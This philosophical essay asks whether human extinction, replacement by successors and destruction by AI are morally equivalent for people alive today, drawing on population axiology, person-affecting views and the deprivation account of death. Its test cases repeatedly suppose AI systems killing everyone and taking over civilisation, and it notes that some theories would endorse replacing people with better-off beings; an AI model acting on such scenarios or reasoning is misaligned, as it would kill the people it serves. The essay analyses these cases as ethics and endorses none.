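# Are human extinction, replacement by successors and destruction by AI morally equivalent for people alive today?

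## The three outcomes and why they might be thought equal

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. An asteroid might kill everyone, or people might stop having children and the last of them would die of old age. The species could also be replaced, either by descendants so altered that nobody would call them human or by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that had taken over the work of civilisation. AI systems might also kill everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether each of these outcomes would be bad, how bad, and why.

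The ethics of human extinction is a young field. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) explains that hardly anyone in the West before the nineteenth century believed humans could die out. Most people accepted the Great Chain of Being, which held that nature is complete because God is perfect, so no species could disappear. Christians also expected the world to end in eternal life for believers, not in human extinction. Systematic work on the full range of positions dates only from about 2015. The subject made headlines around the world in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

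Much of the philosophical argument concerns people who do not exist yet, and how many of them an early end would prevent. A narrower question leaves them out. Take a present-only standpoint, meaning a way of ranking outcomes that gives weight only to people alive now, either to how their lives go or to what they have reason to care about. Is it then equally bad, or equally wrong, for humanity to end with nothing after it, to give way to successors, or to die at the hands of its own machines? (A successor is any being, biological or artificial, that carries on civilisation after *Homo sapiens*.)

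The reason to suspect that the answer might be yes is simple. Everyone now alive will probably be dead within about a century whatever happens. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, starts from the same fact: if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that others will survive them, and Mogensen asks why that should matter. For people who will not be there to see it, the question has extra bite. Spelled out, the argument that it is all one to them goes like this:

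1. Everyone now alive will die, whatever becomes of humanity.
2. So nobody now alive will experience what comes afterwards, whether that is silence, a civilisation of machines or somebody's great-great-grandchildren.
3. What a person never experiences cannot make anything better or worse for that person.
4. So people now alive have nothing at stake in how humanity ends or in what follows it.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Everyone will die, but the first premise leaves out when and how, and a forty-year-old whom an AI system kills next year loses perhaps forty years that she would have lived if people had only stopped having children. At best, then, the argument covers what follows humanity, not what ends it. Even there it depends on the third premise, which many philosophers reject and which awkwardly implies that a mother has nothing at stake in what happens to her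 daughter after her own death. Perhaps a defender can accept that about the mother's welfare and still grant that she has every reason to care. But then the fourth line is false as a claim about people's reasons, even if it holds for their welfare.

So the quick argument does not settle whether the three outcomes are morally equivalent. They differ in several ways at once, and the words people use for them hide some of the differences.

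### Senses of "extinction"

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) uses the term "terminal extinction" for the complete and permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. This matches what biologists mean when they declare a species extinct, which is that its last member has died. Final extinction also requires that the species leave no successors. Normative extinction occurs when successors exist but lack some attribute that whoever is judging thinks they ought to have.

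If genetic engineers produced a new species of "posthumans" over a generation or two, and the remaining unmodified people then died out, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction. The same would be true if people built a population of intelligent machines and then gradually died out. Now suppose the machines conduct research, play music and write poems but are not conscious. Anyone who thinks that value requires a conscious subject will say that this world is no better than an empty one and class it as normative extinction.

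Torres uses the field's standard example of an AI catastrophe, in which a system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. Torres counts this as terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the machine comes after us and anything that comes after us is a successor. It is also normative extinction, because a universe of paperclips lacks whatever made ours worth having. The claim that this is not final extinction depends on a very broad use of "successor". If a successor has to carry on civilisation, a paperclip factory does not qualify, and the same event is final extinction.

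### Definitions of "humanity"

In the phrase "human extinction", "human" is harder to define than "extinction". The simplest definition of humanity is the collection of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. This lets everyone tell when humanity has ended, but Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that hardly anyone holds this definition when pressed. She offers three cases in which the species survives but something still seems to have ended. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it language, art and science. In the third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. In these cases, the species' survival would be little comfort to people who worry about extinction.

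If what matters is what humans can do, it is tempting to define humanity by its capacities, and then the species drops out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, another philosopher, says that his use of the word should take in any new kinds of moral agent to which we give rise. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper which argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's decisions, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for whatever descendants have at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. (A being's moral status is, roughly, how much its interests count for their own sake.)

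Finneron-Burns takes the opposite view. For her, humanity is human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if the bodies, the reason or the flourishing disappears. She admits that anyone who includes bodies must explain why, and she borrows Bernard Williams's explanation that it can matter to us that our species writes the music, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species does.

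If AI systems killed all eight billion people and went on to build a flourishing civilisation of their own, these definitions would give different answers about whether humanity was extinct. It would be extinct on the species definition, and Finneron-Burns agrees. On Bostrom's definition it would not be, because intelligent life that began on Earth would still exist. On the definition in Greaves and MacAskill, the answer would depend on whether the machines had a moral status comparable to ours and whether "descendants" includes beings that killed their makers.

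Greaves and MacAskill classify AI takeover as a "non-extinction" state of the world, because extinction drastically reduces the size of the future population and a takeover need not. An AI in control might settle other star systems and run an enormous workforce of AIs whose lives could go well or badly. But someone can deny that a takeover is extinction and still think it just as terrible. In the same passage, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe "as bad as or worse than human extinction".

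That should temper an accusation Torres builds on these definitions. Torres says that many of the people who warn about extinction do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives, so long as suitable successors take over, and that the public ought to read their warnings with caution. Torres is right that the wording is ambiguous, since someone who wants to preserve the species and someone who would be glad to see it superseded will sign the same statement opposing "human extinction". But a person can be indifferent to the species' disappearance without being indifferent to the killing of its members. Killing everyone alive would still mean eight billion deaths if the definition of humanity included machines, and from a present-only standpoint any assessment has to begin with those deaths.

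### Six test cases

It is safer to compare specific descriptions of events than labels. Six cases cover the three outcomes. In two, humans go extinct and nothing comes after them, in two, successors replace humans without violence, and in the other two, AI systems kill everyone.

| Case | Does it kill people now alive? | Does a successor follow? | What kind of successor? | Who or what causes it? |
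|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childless ending: everyone freely stops having children, and the last person dies after about 120 years | No | No | None | Everyone, by choice |
| Asteroid: a natural impact kills everyone at once | Yes | No | None | Nature |
| Gradual change: over many generations our descendants become alien in body and mind | No | Yes | Our own descendants, much altered | Many generations, with no single author |
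| Peaceful succession: humans die out by natural deaths and AI systems carry on civilisation | No | Yes | AI systems | People, who build the systems and leave no children |
| AI takeover: AI systems kill everyone and carry on a civilisation of their own | Yes | Yes | AI systems | AI systems, and behind them their makers |
| AI annihilation: AI systems kill everyone and nothing of value follows | Yes | No | None, though machines may remain | AI systems, and behind them their makers |

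The six cases include pairs that differ in only one feature, or nearly so. Asteroid and AI annihilation have the same victims and leave the same emptiness afterwards, so if AI annihilation seems worse, it must be because of the cause. Childless ending and Peaceful succession both let everyone live out a natural life, but only Peaceful succession leaves anyone to carry on. Peaceful succession and AI takeover both leave a civilisation of machines, but only in AI takeover did the machines kill people to establish it.

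Each comparison should isolate one difference. Asteroid is instantaneous, so AI annihilation must be too, or the two will also differ in pain and fear. In Peaceful succession, people must give up having children as freely as they do in Childless ending. The last pair is the hardest to match, because machines that would kill eight billion people probably differ in other ways from machines that would wait. To isolate the killing, we have to stipulate that the two civilisations are equally rich and conscious, and that the machines in each treat one another equally well. If someone finds that impossible to imagine, part of their objection to AI takeover is to the character of the successors.

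Four of the cases also cover every combination of two features, whether people are killed and whether a successor civilisation follows. If a successor has some fixed worth to people alive today, then adding one to Childless ending (which gives Peaceful succession) should improve matters by as much as adding one to AI annihilation (which gives AI takeover). Many people will feel that it does not, because they might take some comfort in successors who arrive after the last natural death but none in successors who arrive by murder. If they are right, one cannot evaluate an outcome by scoring killing and succession separately and adding the scores.

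Gradual change is outside the square. It is included because nearly everybody already tolerates something like it, since every generation gives way to one it would have found strange, and because some people argue that replacement by AI is no different in kind.

### Equally bad, equally wrong, or beyond comparison

"Morally equivalent" can mean that the three outcomes are equally bad, or that it would be equally wrong to cause or allow them. Philosophers call claims about value axiological and claims about what one ought to do deontic. Greaves and MacAskill state and defend their thesis separately in each form, because an argument that establishes one form may not establish the other.

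Two outcomes can be equally bad without involving equal wrongdoing. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would be about as bad as anything could be for the people it killed, but nobody would have acted wrongly, because no agent caused it. AI annihilation might be exactly as bad for its victims, and it would also raise the question of who had wronged them: the people who built and released the systems, or the systems themselves, if they can do wrong. Wrongdoing can also be equal when the outcomes differ. For example, two companies that take the same reckless gamble with everyone's lives may act equally wrongly even if only one of them causes a catastrophe.

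People easily mistake incomparability for equality. Someone who finds neither Childless ending nor Peaceful succession better than the other may conclude that the two are equally bad. But perhaps they cannot be compared, because the considerations on each side have no common measure. To tell equality from incomparability, suppose Peaceful succession also gave everyone now alive one extra pleasant afternoon. If the outcomes had been exactly equal, Peaceful succession would now be better. If the person still cannot say which is better, the outcomes were not equal to begin with. The difference matters in practice because it is acceptable to choose between equal outcomes by tossing a coin, and it is far from obvious that this is acceptable when the outcomes are incomparable.

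### Where the badness of extinction lies

The standard classification of views on extinction starts from Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any pain and early death it involves, while being extinct is the lasting state in which no humans exist. Two people may agree that it would be bad for a pandemic to wipe out humanity, one because of the suffering and the eight billion shortened lives, and the other partly for that reason but mostly because of everything that would then never happen.

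This leads to three families of view. An equivalence view holds that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, because afterwards nobody remains to suffer from humanity's absence. A further-loss view holds that being extinct is also bad. Its defenders disagree about whether the loss is of future happiness, the arts and sciences, the only moral agents in the known universe, or business that earlier generations left unfinished. A pro-extinctionist view holds that being extinct would be better than carrying on, for instance because human life contains too much suffering or because humans ruin the planet for other species.

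A graph can show how the three families of views differ. Suppose a catastrophe spreads over a week, and the graph plots the badness of the situation against the share of humanity killed. The line rises as more people die, and the three families mostly agree on this part, since most pro-extinctionists condemn killing as a way to reach their goal. They disagree about what happens at 100 per cent. On an equivalence view the line levels off, on a further-loss view it jumps by a little or a lot depending on the size of the loss, and on a pro-extinctionist view it falls.

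In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replies to Torres's use of this scheme for superintelligent AI. Vilaça objects that Torres never explains why these three positions are the main ones, and that Torres attributes opinions to whole movements based on a few texts. The second objection is a fair warning against generalizing about what "transhumanists believe". The first can be answered, because the three positions cover every option unless being extinct and continuing to exist cannot be compared. Being extinct either adds nothing to the badness of the process of going extinct, makes things worse, or makes them better. But the scheme does not fix the meaning of "extinct", which depends on how humanity is defined. As Torres points out, someone who hopes that posthumans will supplant *Homo sapiens* is a pro-extinctionist if "human" refers to the species.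 On Bostrom's definition, the same person may want humanity to survive.

The jump in the graph comes from Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last one per cent also prevents all future generations. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion people could live on Earth in that time, which is more than 60,000 for every person alive today.

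From a present-only standpoint, the popular answer is right if we count only deaths. In a population of eight billion, a war that kills 99 per cent of people kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. The step from peace to the first war is therefore 99 times as large as the step from the first war to extinction. Parfit's main reason for disagreeing concerns future people, whom this standpoint leaves out.

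Further-loss views may still be relevant from a present-only standpoint. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Parfit also described people who care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements lie centuries ahead. Whether someone who will be dead by 2100 has a stake in the music of 2500 is debatable, but anyone who takes a present-only standpoint has to answer that question, because it concerns a person alive today. The jump in loss also need not come when exactly 100 per cent of people have died. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is over once a single couple is left with no prospect of rebuilding. If so, most of what these people care about is lost before the last death.

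The "equivalence view" equates the badness of extinction with the badness of going extinct. Despite its name, it does not imply that all endings are equally bad, because the ways of going extinct differ enormously. On this view, Childless ending is not bad at all if everyone truly chooses it and nobody suffers, while AI annihilation is about the worst thing that could happen, because no catastrophe could have a higher death toll. The view also judges Childless ending and Asteroid very differently, though both are cases of extinction, and it ranks every AI killing as far worse than every peaceful handover.

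On this view, only people alive now count, so whether humans have a successor makes no moral difference by itself. Childless ending and Peaceful succession are equal if people live equally well in both, and AI annihilation and AI takeover are equal if the killing is the same. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar equality for almost the opposite reason. An equivalence theorist can be indifferent to both peaceful endings, but she sees the end of humanity in each. In her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, because what was valuable was human and is gone either way.

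## What it means to judge from the standpoint of people now alive

To leave future people out of a comparison, one needs a rule for whose interests count. "Only people alive now" is one such rule. It has close relatives, and philosophers do not always keep them apart. The rules belong to population axiology, the study of when one state of affairs is better than another if the two may contain different people, or different numbers of people. Four of them matter here, in the terms that Greaves uses in *Population axiology*:

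- Presentism: only people alive now count.
- Necessitarianism: only people who will exist whatever we choose count.
- Actualism: only people who do exist or will in fact exist count.
- The total view, or totalism: everyone who ever lives counts, and the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a park. A six-year-old girl who lives nearby counts under all four rules. A couple elsewhere will conceive a boy next spring whatever the council does, so he counts for a necessitarian but not for a presentist. If the council builds the park, another couple will meet there and have a daughter. A necessitarian ignores her because her existence depends on the decision, while an actualist includes her if the council builds the park. On the total view, her whole life counts as one of the park's benefits.

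Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism are all person-affecting views. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines these as views on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on when that person exists, or on whether they exist in any case. He gives the example of a $4,500 donation that could either save a child from malaria, who would then live another 70 years, or reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity's survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, that reduction is worth ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. The total view therefore favours reducing the risk of extinction, while a presentist would save the child.

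### Narveson's argument and the intuition of neutrality

The classic argument for leaving out possible people comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics had said that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many happy children as we can. Narveson replied that every utilitarian duty exists for the sake of somebody's happiness, so we must be able to say whose. If a couple decide against having a happy child, nobody is less happy than they would have been. If they have the child, the child is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

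Narveson tells a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. It will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. No Fervian will be any happier, and they would be right to feel cheated. Narveson thinks that anyone who recommends having children because it raises the general happiness misleads people in the same way. He adds that we have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many promises as possible so that we can keep them.

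He later summed this up in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He does not extend the neutrality to misery. A duty to relieve suffering is broken only if someone exists whose suffering we failed to relieve. A couple create such a person if they have a child they know will be wretched, but not if they decline to have a happy one. At the end of the 1967 paper he denies that a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without.

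Narveson has since given up utilitarianism and softened the last answer. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he grants that it is good for there to be people leading good lives. He still denies that being brought into existence benefits them, or that we owe them anything before they exist. On this later view, the end of humanity could be a great pity without wronging the people who never get to live.

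An early reply by Derek Parfit, Narveson's most persistent critic, was *On Doing the Best for Our Children*. It contrasted an "impersonal" principle, that we ought to increase happiness, with the "person-affecting" kind that Narveson wanted, on which it is better to do what affects people for the better. Four decades later, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) criticized the uneven treatment of happiness and misery. If we caused Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years, that would be bad for Sam, even though Sam would otherwise never have existed. Parfit argues that if existence can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, it can be good for someone in the same way. Our reasons to avoid harm may be stronger than our reasons to confer benefits, but he thinks this is only a difference of degree. Parfit's argument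 seems right about value, but it does less damage to Narveson's claim about duty, since a person who never exists still has no complaint.

Many people share the feeling behind Narveson's slogan. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) described it as the thought that adding people has no value if it doesn't benefit those already living, and examined how hard it is to build this thought into a coherent theory. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls it the intuition of neutrality.

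Calling the addition of a person "neutral" cannot mean that a world with her is exactly as good as the same world without her. If it did, a world where she has a well-being of 5 and a world where she has a well-being of 100 would both be exactly as good as the world without her, and so exactly as good as each other, but the second is plainly better. Greaves, who credits this argument to Broome, considers three other ways to capture the intuition. The first is to say that worlds with different populations cannot be compared at all. The second is to minimise harm, measured by how far each person who exists falls short of the best life open to them, so that nobody is harmed by never existing. The third is to count only some people, as presentism does. Presentism gives no weight to the difference between 5 and 100 until the added person exists.

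### The non-identity problem

Parfit imagines a woman, Clare, who can conceive a child now or in two months. A child conceived now will die of a disease at forty, while a child conceived later will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she does not, it is hard to say whom she has harmed. The child who dies at forty has a life well worth living, and if Clare had waited, a different child would have been born instead.

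The non-identity problem arises when a choice affects who will exist. It is a problem for any theory on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Pummer points out in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that a carbon policy changes when and how people conceive, and therefore who exists later. Parfit observes that such effects spread without fading, so two policies eventually lead to two quite different populations. A decision about whether to build AI successors would surely also change who exists later.

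Parfit concludes that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for anyone. Other philosophers, including David Boonin, hold that a choice like Clare's is not wrong, though Boonin agrees that it makes things worse. He has to say something similar about a society that slightly raises its standard of living with an energy policy whose waste will kill tens of thousands of people five centuries later. He admits that this is hard to believe but thinks the alternatives are worse.

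Philosophers now classify person-affecting views by whether they permit us to create a worse-off person when we could instead create a different, better-off one. In Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, narrow views permit this, while wide views require us to create the better-off person if we create either. Neither kind of view requires us to create anyone.

Thornley argues that narrow views have implausible implications when there is a third option. Suppose we can create either Amy with a well-being of 1 or Bobby with a well-being of 100. A narrow view permits both choices. Now suppose we can also create both people at 10. If the view still permits creating Amy at 1, it lets us leave her there when we could raise her to 10 and the only other effect would be to give Bobby a decent life. If it permits creating both at 10, it lets us cut Bobby's well-being from 100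 to 10 just to add a mediocre life for Amy. If it permits only creating Bobby at 100, then creating Amy at 1 has become wrong because we gained an option that is itself impermissible. Wide views have a different problem, because on them the permissibility of the same choices can depend on whether someone carries them out by pulling one lever or two.

In his last paper, Parfit also defends the Wide Principle, which goes further than a wide view in Thornley's sense. Under this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not they are the same people, and being brought into a good life counts as a benefit. Parfit applies it to a case similar to Childless ending, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and give up having children. A presentist must prefer this to an ordinary future because everyone now alive gains by it, but Parfit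 thinks it would probably be very much worse.

### Three worlds compared

Suppose that the 8 billion people now alive lead the same lives in three possible worlds, and that each life has a well-being of 50. In Empty World, nobody follows them, as in Childless ending. In Human World, 100 billion more humans follow, each with a well-being of 50. In AI World, 100 billion conscious AIs follow instead, as in Peaceful succession, also with a well-being of 50 each. The table gives the sums of well-being in billions of units.

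| World | People now alive | Those who follow | Total by presentism | Total by the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty World | 8 × 50 = 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Human World | 8 × 50 = 400 | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 400 | 5,400 |
| AI World | 8 × 50 = 400 | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 400 | 5,400 |

Presentism ranks the three worlds equally. The total view ranks Human World and AI World equally, and both far above Empty World. Neither view gives any weight to the difference between humans and AIs as such, because presentists disregard everyone who comes later and defenders of the total view count well-being the same whatever kind of being has it.

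Necessitarianism agrees with presentism here, because only the 8 billion people alive today exist in all three worlds. Under actualism, the ranking depends on which world will come about. If it is Human World, its 100 billion humans count and the AIs do not, so Human World scores 5,400 and the other two score 400 each. If it is AI World, AI World leads by the same margin. If it is Empty World, all three tie. Whatever we do therefore turns out to be at least as good as any alternative, so actualism gives little help in deciding what to do. Greaves objects that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on which one comes about.

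If the well-being of each AI rises from 50 to 60, presentism still ranks the worlds equal, but the total view now ranks AI World first, at 6,400. When Human World and AI World are the only options, a narrow view permits either. A wide view seems to require AI World, which is surprising for a person-affecting view, because its definition doesn't rule out pairing each possible human with a possible machine that would be better off.

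The scores change if people die early. Suppose AI systems kill everyone next year, reducing each living person's lifetime well-being from 50 to 30, and 100 billion AIs with a well-being of 50 follow. For a presentist, this AI takeover scores 240, well below the 400 of Childless ending. On the total view it scores 5,240, about thirteen times as much as Childless ending. The summary of *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists many consequentialist views, some of them person-affecting, that would in principle endorse killing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings. Presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism do not endorse this.

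All of these sums assume that present people's lives are the same whatever follows them, which may be false. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value doing now depends on the expectation that others will live after them.

### A takeover 150 years from now

Presentism has a serious difficulty with time. Suppose that humanity carries on as usual until AI systems kill everyone in 2176, 150 years from now. Call this Late takeover. Unless medicine greatly extends lifespans, everyone alive today will have died by then. If their lives go equally well in each case, presentism ranks Late takeover equal to both Childless ending and a future in which AI systems never attack anyone.

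The people alive in 2176 would not agree. If there are 8 billion of them and the attack reduces each person's lifetime well-being from 50 to 30, presentism applied in 2176 gives the takeover a total of 240 billion and a peaceful future 400 billion. It also stops ranking Late takeover level with Childless ending, in which these people would never have existed. If we simply add up their well-being, as Greaves does when she tests such theories, Late takeover comes out better, at 240 billion against zero. A person-affecting theorist may reply that existing cannot be better for anyone than not existing, in which case presentism in 2176 does not rank the two histories. Either way, changing only the date of judgment removes the tie between them.

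This refutes presentism as an account of which outcome is better overall. Greaves gives a simpler case against it. In one future everybody is blissful, in another everybody lives in hell, and nobody in either future is alive yet. Under presentism the two futures are equally good, which she calls "obviously absurd". She also finds few, if any, serious defenders of the theory. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) describes a country that can make its present citizens slightly better off with an energy system whose waste will make later generations miserable. Under presentism, the country should choose that system. By the same reasoning, people today should save a little money by taking fewer precautions against Late takeover.

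Necessitarianism does not reliably do better. A necessitarian can condemn burying a bomb with a 150-year timer if the burying does not affect who is born, because the victims would have existed anyway. But a decision large enough to cause an AI takeover in 2176 would almost certainly also affect who is alive then. The victims would not have existed without that decision, so a necessitarian does not count them. Under actualism, they count if the takeover will in fact happen. But they exist only in that future, so their good years before the attack count in its favour.

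Presentism still has a more modest use, as a fair way to find out what is at stake for people now alive. A policy can be better for France and worse for Germany without contradiction, because "better for France" is not a verdict on the policy as a whole. In the same way, Late takeover can leave the interests of people alive in 2026 unaffected and be a catastrophe for people alive in 2176. A contradiction arises only if someone drops the qualification and says that the outcomes are equally good. The present-only standpoint therefore cannot settle what people now alive ought to do, and a tie on this measure does not justify ignoring the people of 2176.

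### Children born next year

Presentism leaves out people who will be born in the next few years, as well as those who will live 150 years from now. An AI takeover ten years from now might kill a girl of eleven and her brother of eight. Presentism applied today would count only the girl's death, because her brother has not been born yet.

For events in the near future, this omission makes presentism understate how bad the takeover would be, but it rarely changes the order of the outcomes, because nearly all of the 8 billion people presentism counts are among the victims. The error grows the longer the disaster is delayed. After about 120 years, when everyone now alive will have died, presentism counts no harm from it.

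It is tempting to mend the rule by adding everyone who will come to exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, describes a person-affecting utilitarian whose obligations run to existing people and to "those persons that will come to exist". On that view, he writes, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. But he adds that the extension makes little difference in practice. Almost anything with a significant effect on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so there are typically no future people whom we make better or worse off. He excepts embryos and fetuses, which already exist and may become people whose lives we can affect. A baby due next spring is therefore in a different position from one whom nobody has yet conceived. (Bostrom also notes that someone with this view must care about the speed of technology as well as its safety, since people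 now alive could die of old age while they wait.)

Necessitarianism handles next year's children well in some choices and badly in others. Suppose we can give them good childhoods or bad ones, and the same children will be born either way. The necessitarian counts them and prefers the good childhoods. If we add Childless ending as a third option, the children might not be born, so the necessitarian stops counting them and ranks the good and bad childhoods equally. Greaves objects to necessitarianism in general because its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. The problem is especially awkward here because it arises in any comparison that includes Childless ending.

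It seems more sensible to keep the standpoint fixed at people alive now, while remembering that it omits people not yet born. In a year, the people alive will include children born after today, and anyone planning further ahead than that knows that the group will have changed before the plan is complete.

### Welfare and reasons

Greaves defines presentism in terms of well-being, so it is the welfare version of the present-only standpoint. The reasons version concerns what people now alive have reason to want, protect or regret, and it can lead to a different judgment of the same event.

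Imagine a retired forester who enjoys planting oaks that will take 150 years to mature. If he dies content and a developer fells the oaks forty years later, it is hard to point to any part of his life that goes worse. Yet he had reason to care whether they survived, and he would have had reason to object to the developer's plan if he had learned of it.

Late takeover has the same structure. It may not reduce the welfare of a woman who is thirty today and never hears of it. But she might be teaching her children a language that few people still speak, or working on a cure she does not expect to see finished. She has reason to care whether people in 2176 are alive to speak the language and use the cure. The reasons version counts this concern because it is hers, and gives no weight to the interests of people in 2176.

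Narveson's argument is compatible with this, though it is often taken to show that the future is not our concern. In 1967 he allowed that people may properly prefer a larger population to a smaller one, so long as they do not mistake the preference for a duty. He later added that parents, and benevolent people in general, are simply glad that there are happy people in the world. He denies that we owe possible people anything. Someone can accept that the 100 billion inhabitants of Human World have no claim on us and still want Human World very much.

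Under the reasons version, how much the outcomes differ depends on what reasons are. If reasons come only from what each person wants, then Empty World, Human World and AI World could rank in any order, since some people want grandchildren, others would welcome machine successors, and a few would prefer an empty planet. If some things are worth caring about whatever anyone wants, people can be mistaken about what they have reason to prefer. The philosopher Johann Frick takes this second view when he argues that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

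If the woman's only reason to care about 2176 is that being killed would be bad for the people killed, a sceptic may suspect that her reason rests entirely on future people's interests. That is true of some reasons to care about the future but not others. To tell them apart, imagine that nobody now alive had any attachment to what comes later. The case for keeping a particular language alive would be much weaker, but the case against killing 8 billion people in 2176 would be just as strong. The case against the killing therefore doesn't depend on the reasons of people now alive, and belongs to a wider morality that counts future people directly.

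The line between welfare and reasons also depends on what welfare is. If how well a life goes depends only on the experiences in it, nothing after death can affect it. Other theories say that a life goes better when the person's desires are fulfilled, and some of them include desires about what happens after the person's death. Bostrom allows for this when he says that our effect on the well-being of past people is small or even zero, depending on one's conception of well-being. On a theory that includes such desires, the takeover in 2176 makes the woman's life go somewhat worse, although she died a century earlier.

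## What each outcome costs people now alive

Everyone now alive dies in all six test cases. In three of them people die of old age over the next century or so, and in the other three everyone dies at once, including children. How much this difference matters to them depends on whether and why an early death is bad for the person who dies.

### Why an early death is bad

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to fear. In his view, everything good or bad for us lies in experience, and death ends experience. Death can't harm us while we are alive, because it hasn't happened yet, or afterwards, because we no longer exist. A painful illness is bad on this view, but the death that ends it is not. His view is the source of the third premise in the quick argument that people now alive have nothing at stake in what follows humanity.

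The Epicurean view ranks the test cases strangely. It implies that an asteroid that killed everyone instantly and without warning would not harm its victims. Childless ending would be worse for people now alive, because the last survivors would suffer as they grew old with nobody to look after them.

The usual alternative is the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. Suppose a bus kills a woman of forty who would otherwise have lived happily until eighty. On this account, her death is bad for her because it deprives her of those forty years, making her life worse than the longer one she would have had. This can be true even if being dead doesn't feel like anything.

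An Epicurean will ask when the woman killed by the bus suffers this loss, since she has lost nothing before the accident and no longer exists after it. But she may be harmed even if we can't say when. If a letter offering a student a scholarship goes astray and she never hears of it, her life goes worse than it might have, though there may be no particular day on which she is harmed. The Epicurean can object that the student at least exists throughout. But the death still has an identifiable victim, the woman who lived for forty years before it.

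Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that nobody regrets the endless time before their own birth, so nobody should regret the time after their death. Nagel replied that a person who dies could have died later, but anyone born much earlier than that person would have been somebody else.

On the deprivation account, how bad a death is for someone depends on what they would otherwise have had. Someone who would have died the next day anyway loses a day, and someone who faced nothing but agony may lose nothing worth having.

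### 320 billion years of life

Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive have an average of 40 years left to live. He subtracts the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds the result. If something killed all 8 billion people tomorrow, they would lose about 320 billion years of life in total.

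| Case | Years of life that people now alive lose | Other costs to them |
|---|---|---|
| Childless ending | None | Hardship and loneliness for the last survivors |
| Asteroid | 320 billion | None, if it is instantaneous |
| Gradual change | None | Few, since most of the change comes after their deaths |
| Peaceful succession | None | As in Childless ending, though machines could help |
| AI takeover | 320 billion | Pain and fear, depending on the method |
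| AI annihilation | 320 billion | Pain and fear, depending on the method |

These cases differ in when and how people die, not in how many die. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate ordinary mortality also reaches 8 billion deaths in about 129 years.

On the welfare version of the present-only standpoint, an asteroid strike, an AI takeover and AI annihilation are equally bad if the deaths are alike. All three take the same 320 billion years of life, whether or not the AI later creates anything of value. They are all far worse than the three endings in which nobody is killed.

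The total combines very different individual losses. A girl of five loses perhaps seventy years and a man of eighty-five perhaps six, so on this measure her death is more than ten times as bad as his. Some people will find that obvious and others will find it offensive. The difference does not affect the comparison among the three killings, because both people die in each.

### The last people alive

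People can also suffer from knowing that they are the last. Torres argues that a catastrophe that ends humanity differs from other catastrophes, even for someone who sees no harm in the absence of humans afterwards. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. In a catastrophe that ends humanity, they lose that comfort and face the deaths of their friends and children together with their own. Mary Shelley explored this idea in her novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague leaves one survivor, Lionel Verney.

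People would experience this extra suffering only if they had warning. An unexpected impact that killed everyone instantly would cause none, while an AI attack that lasted a week would give almost everyone time to understand what was happening. A week of terror for 8 billion people comes to about 150 million years of terror. To match the loss of 320 billion years of life, each week of terror would have to be about 2,000 times as bad as an ordinary week is good. An Epicurean would count only the terror, but for anyone who accepts the deprivation account, the lost years probably outweigh it.

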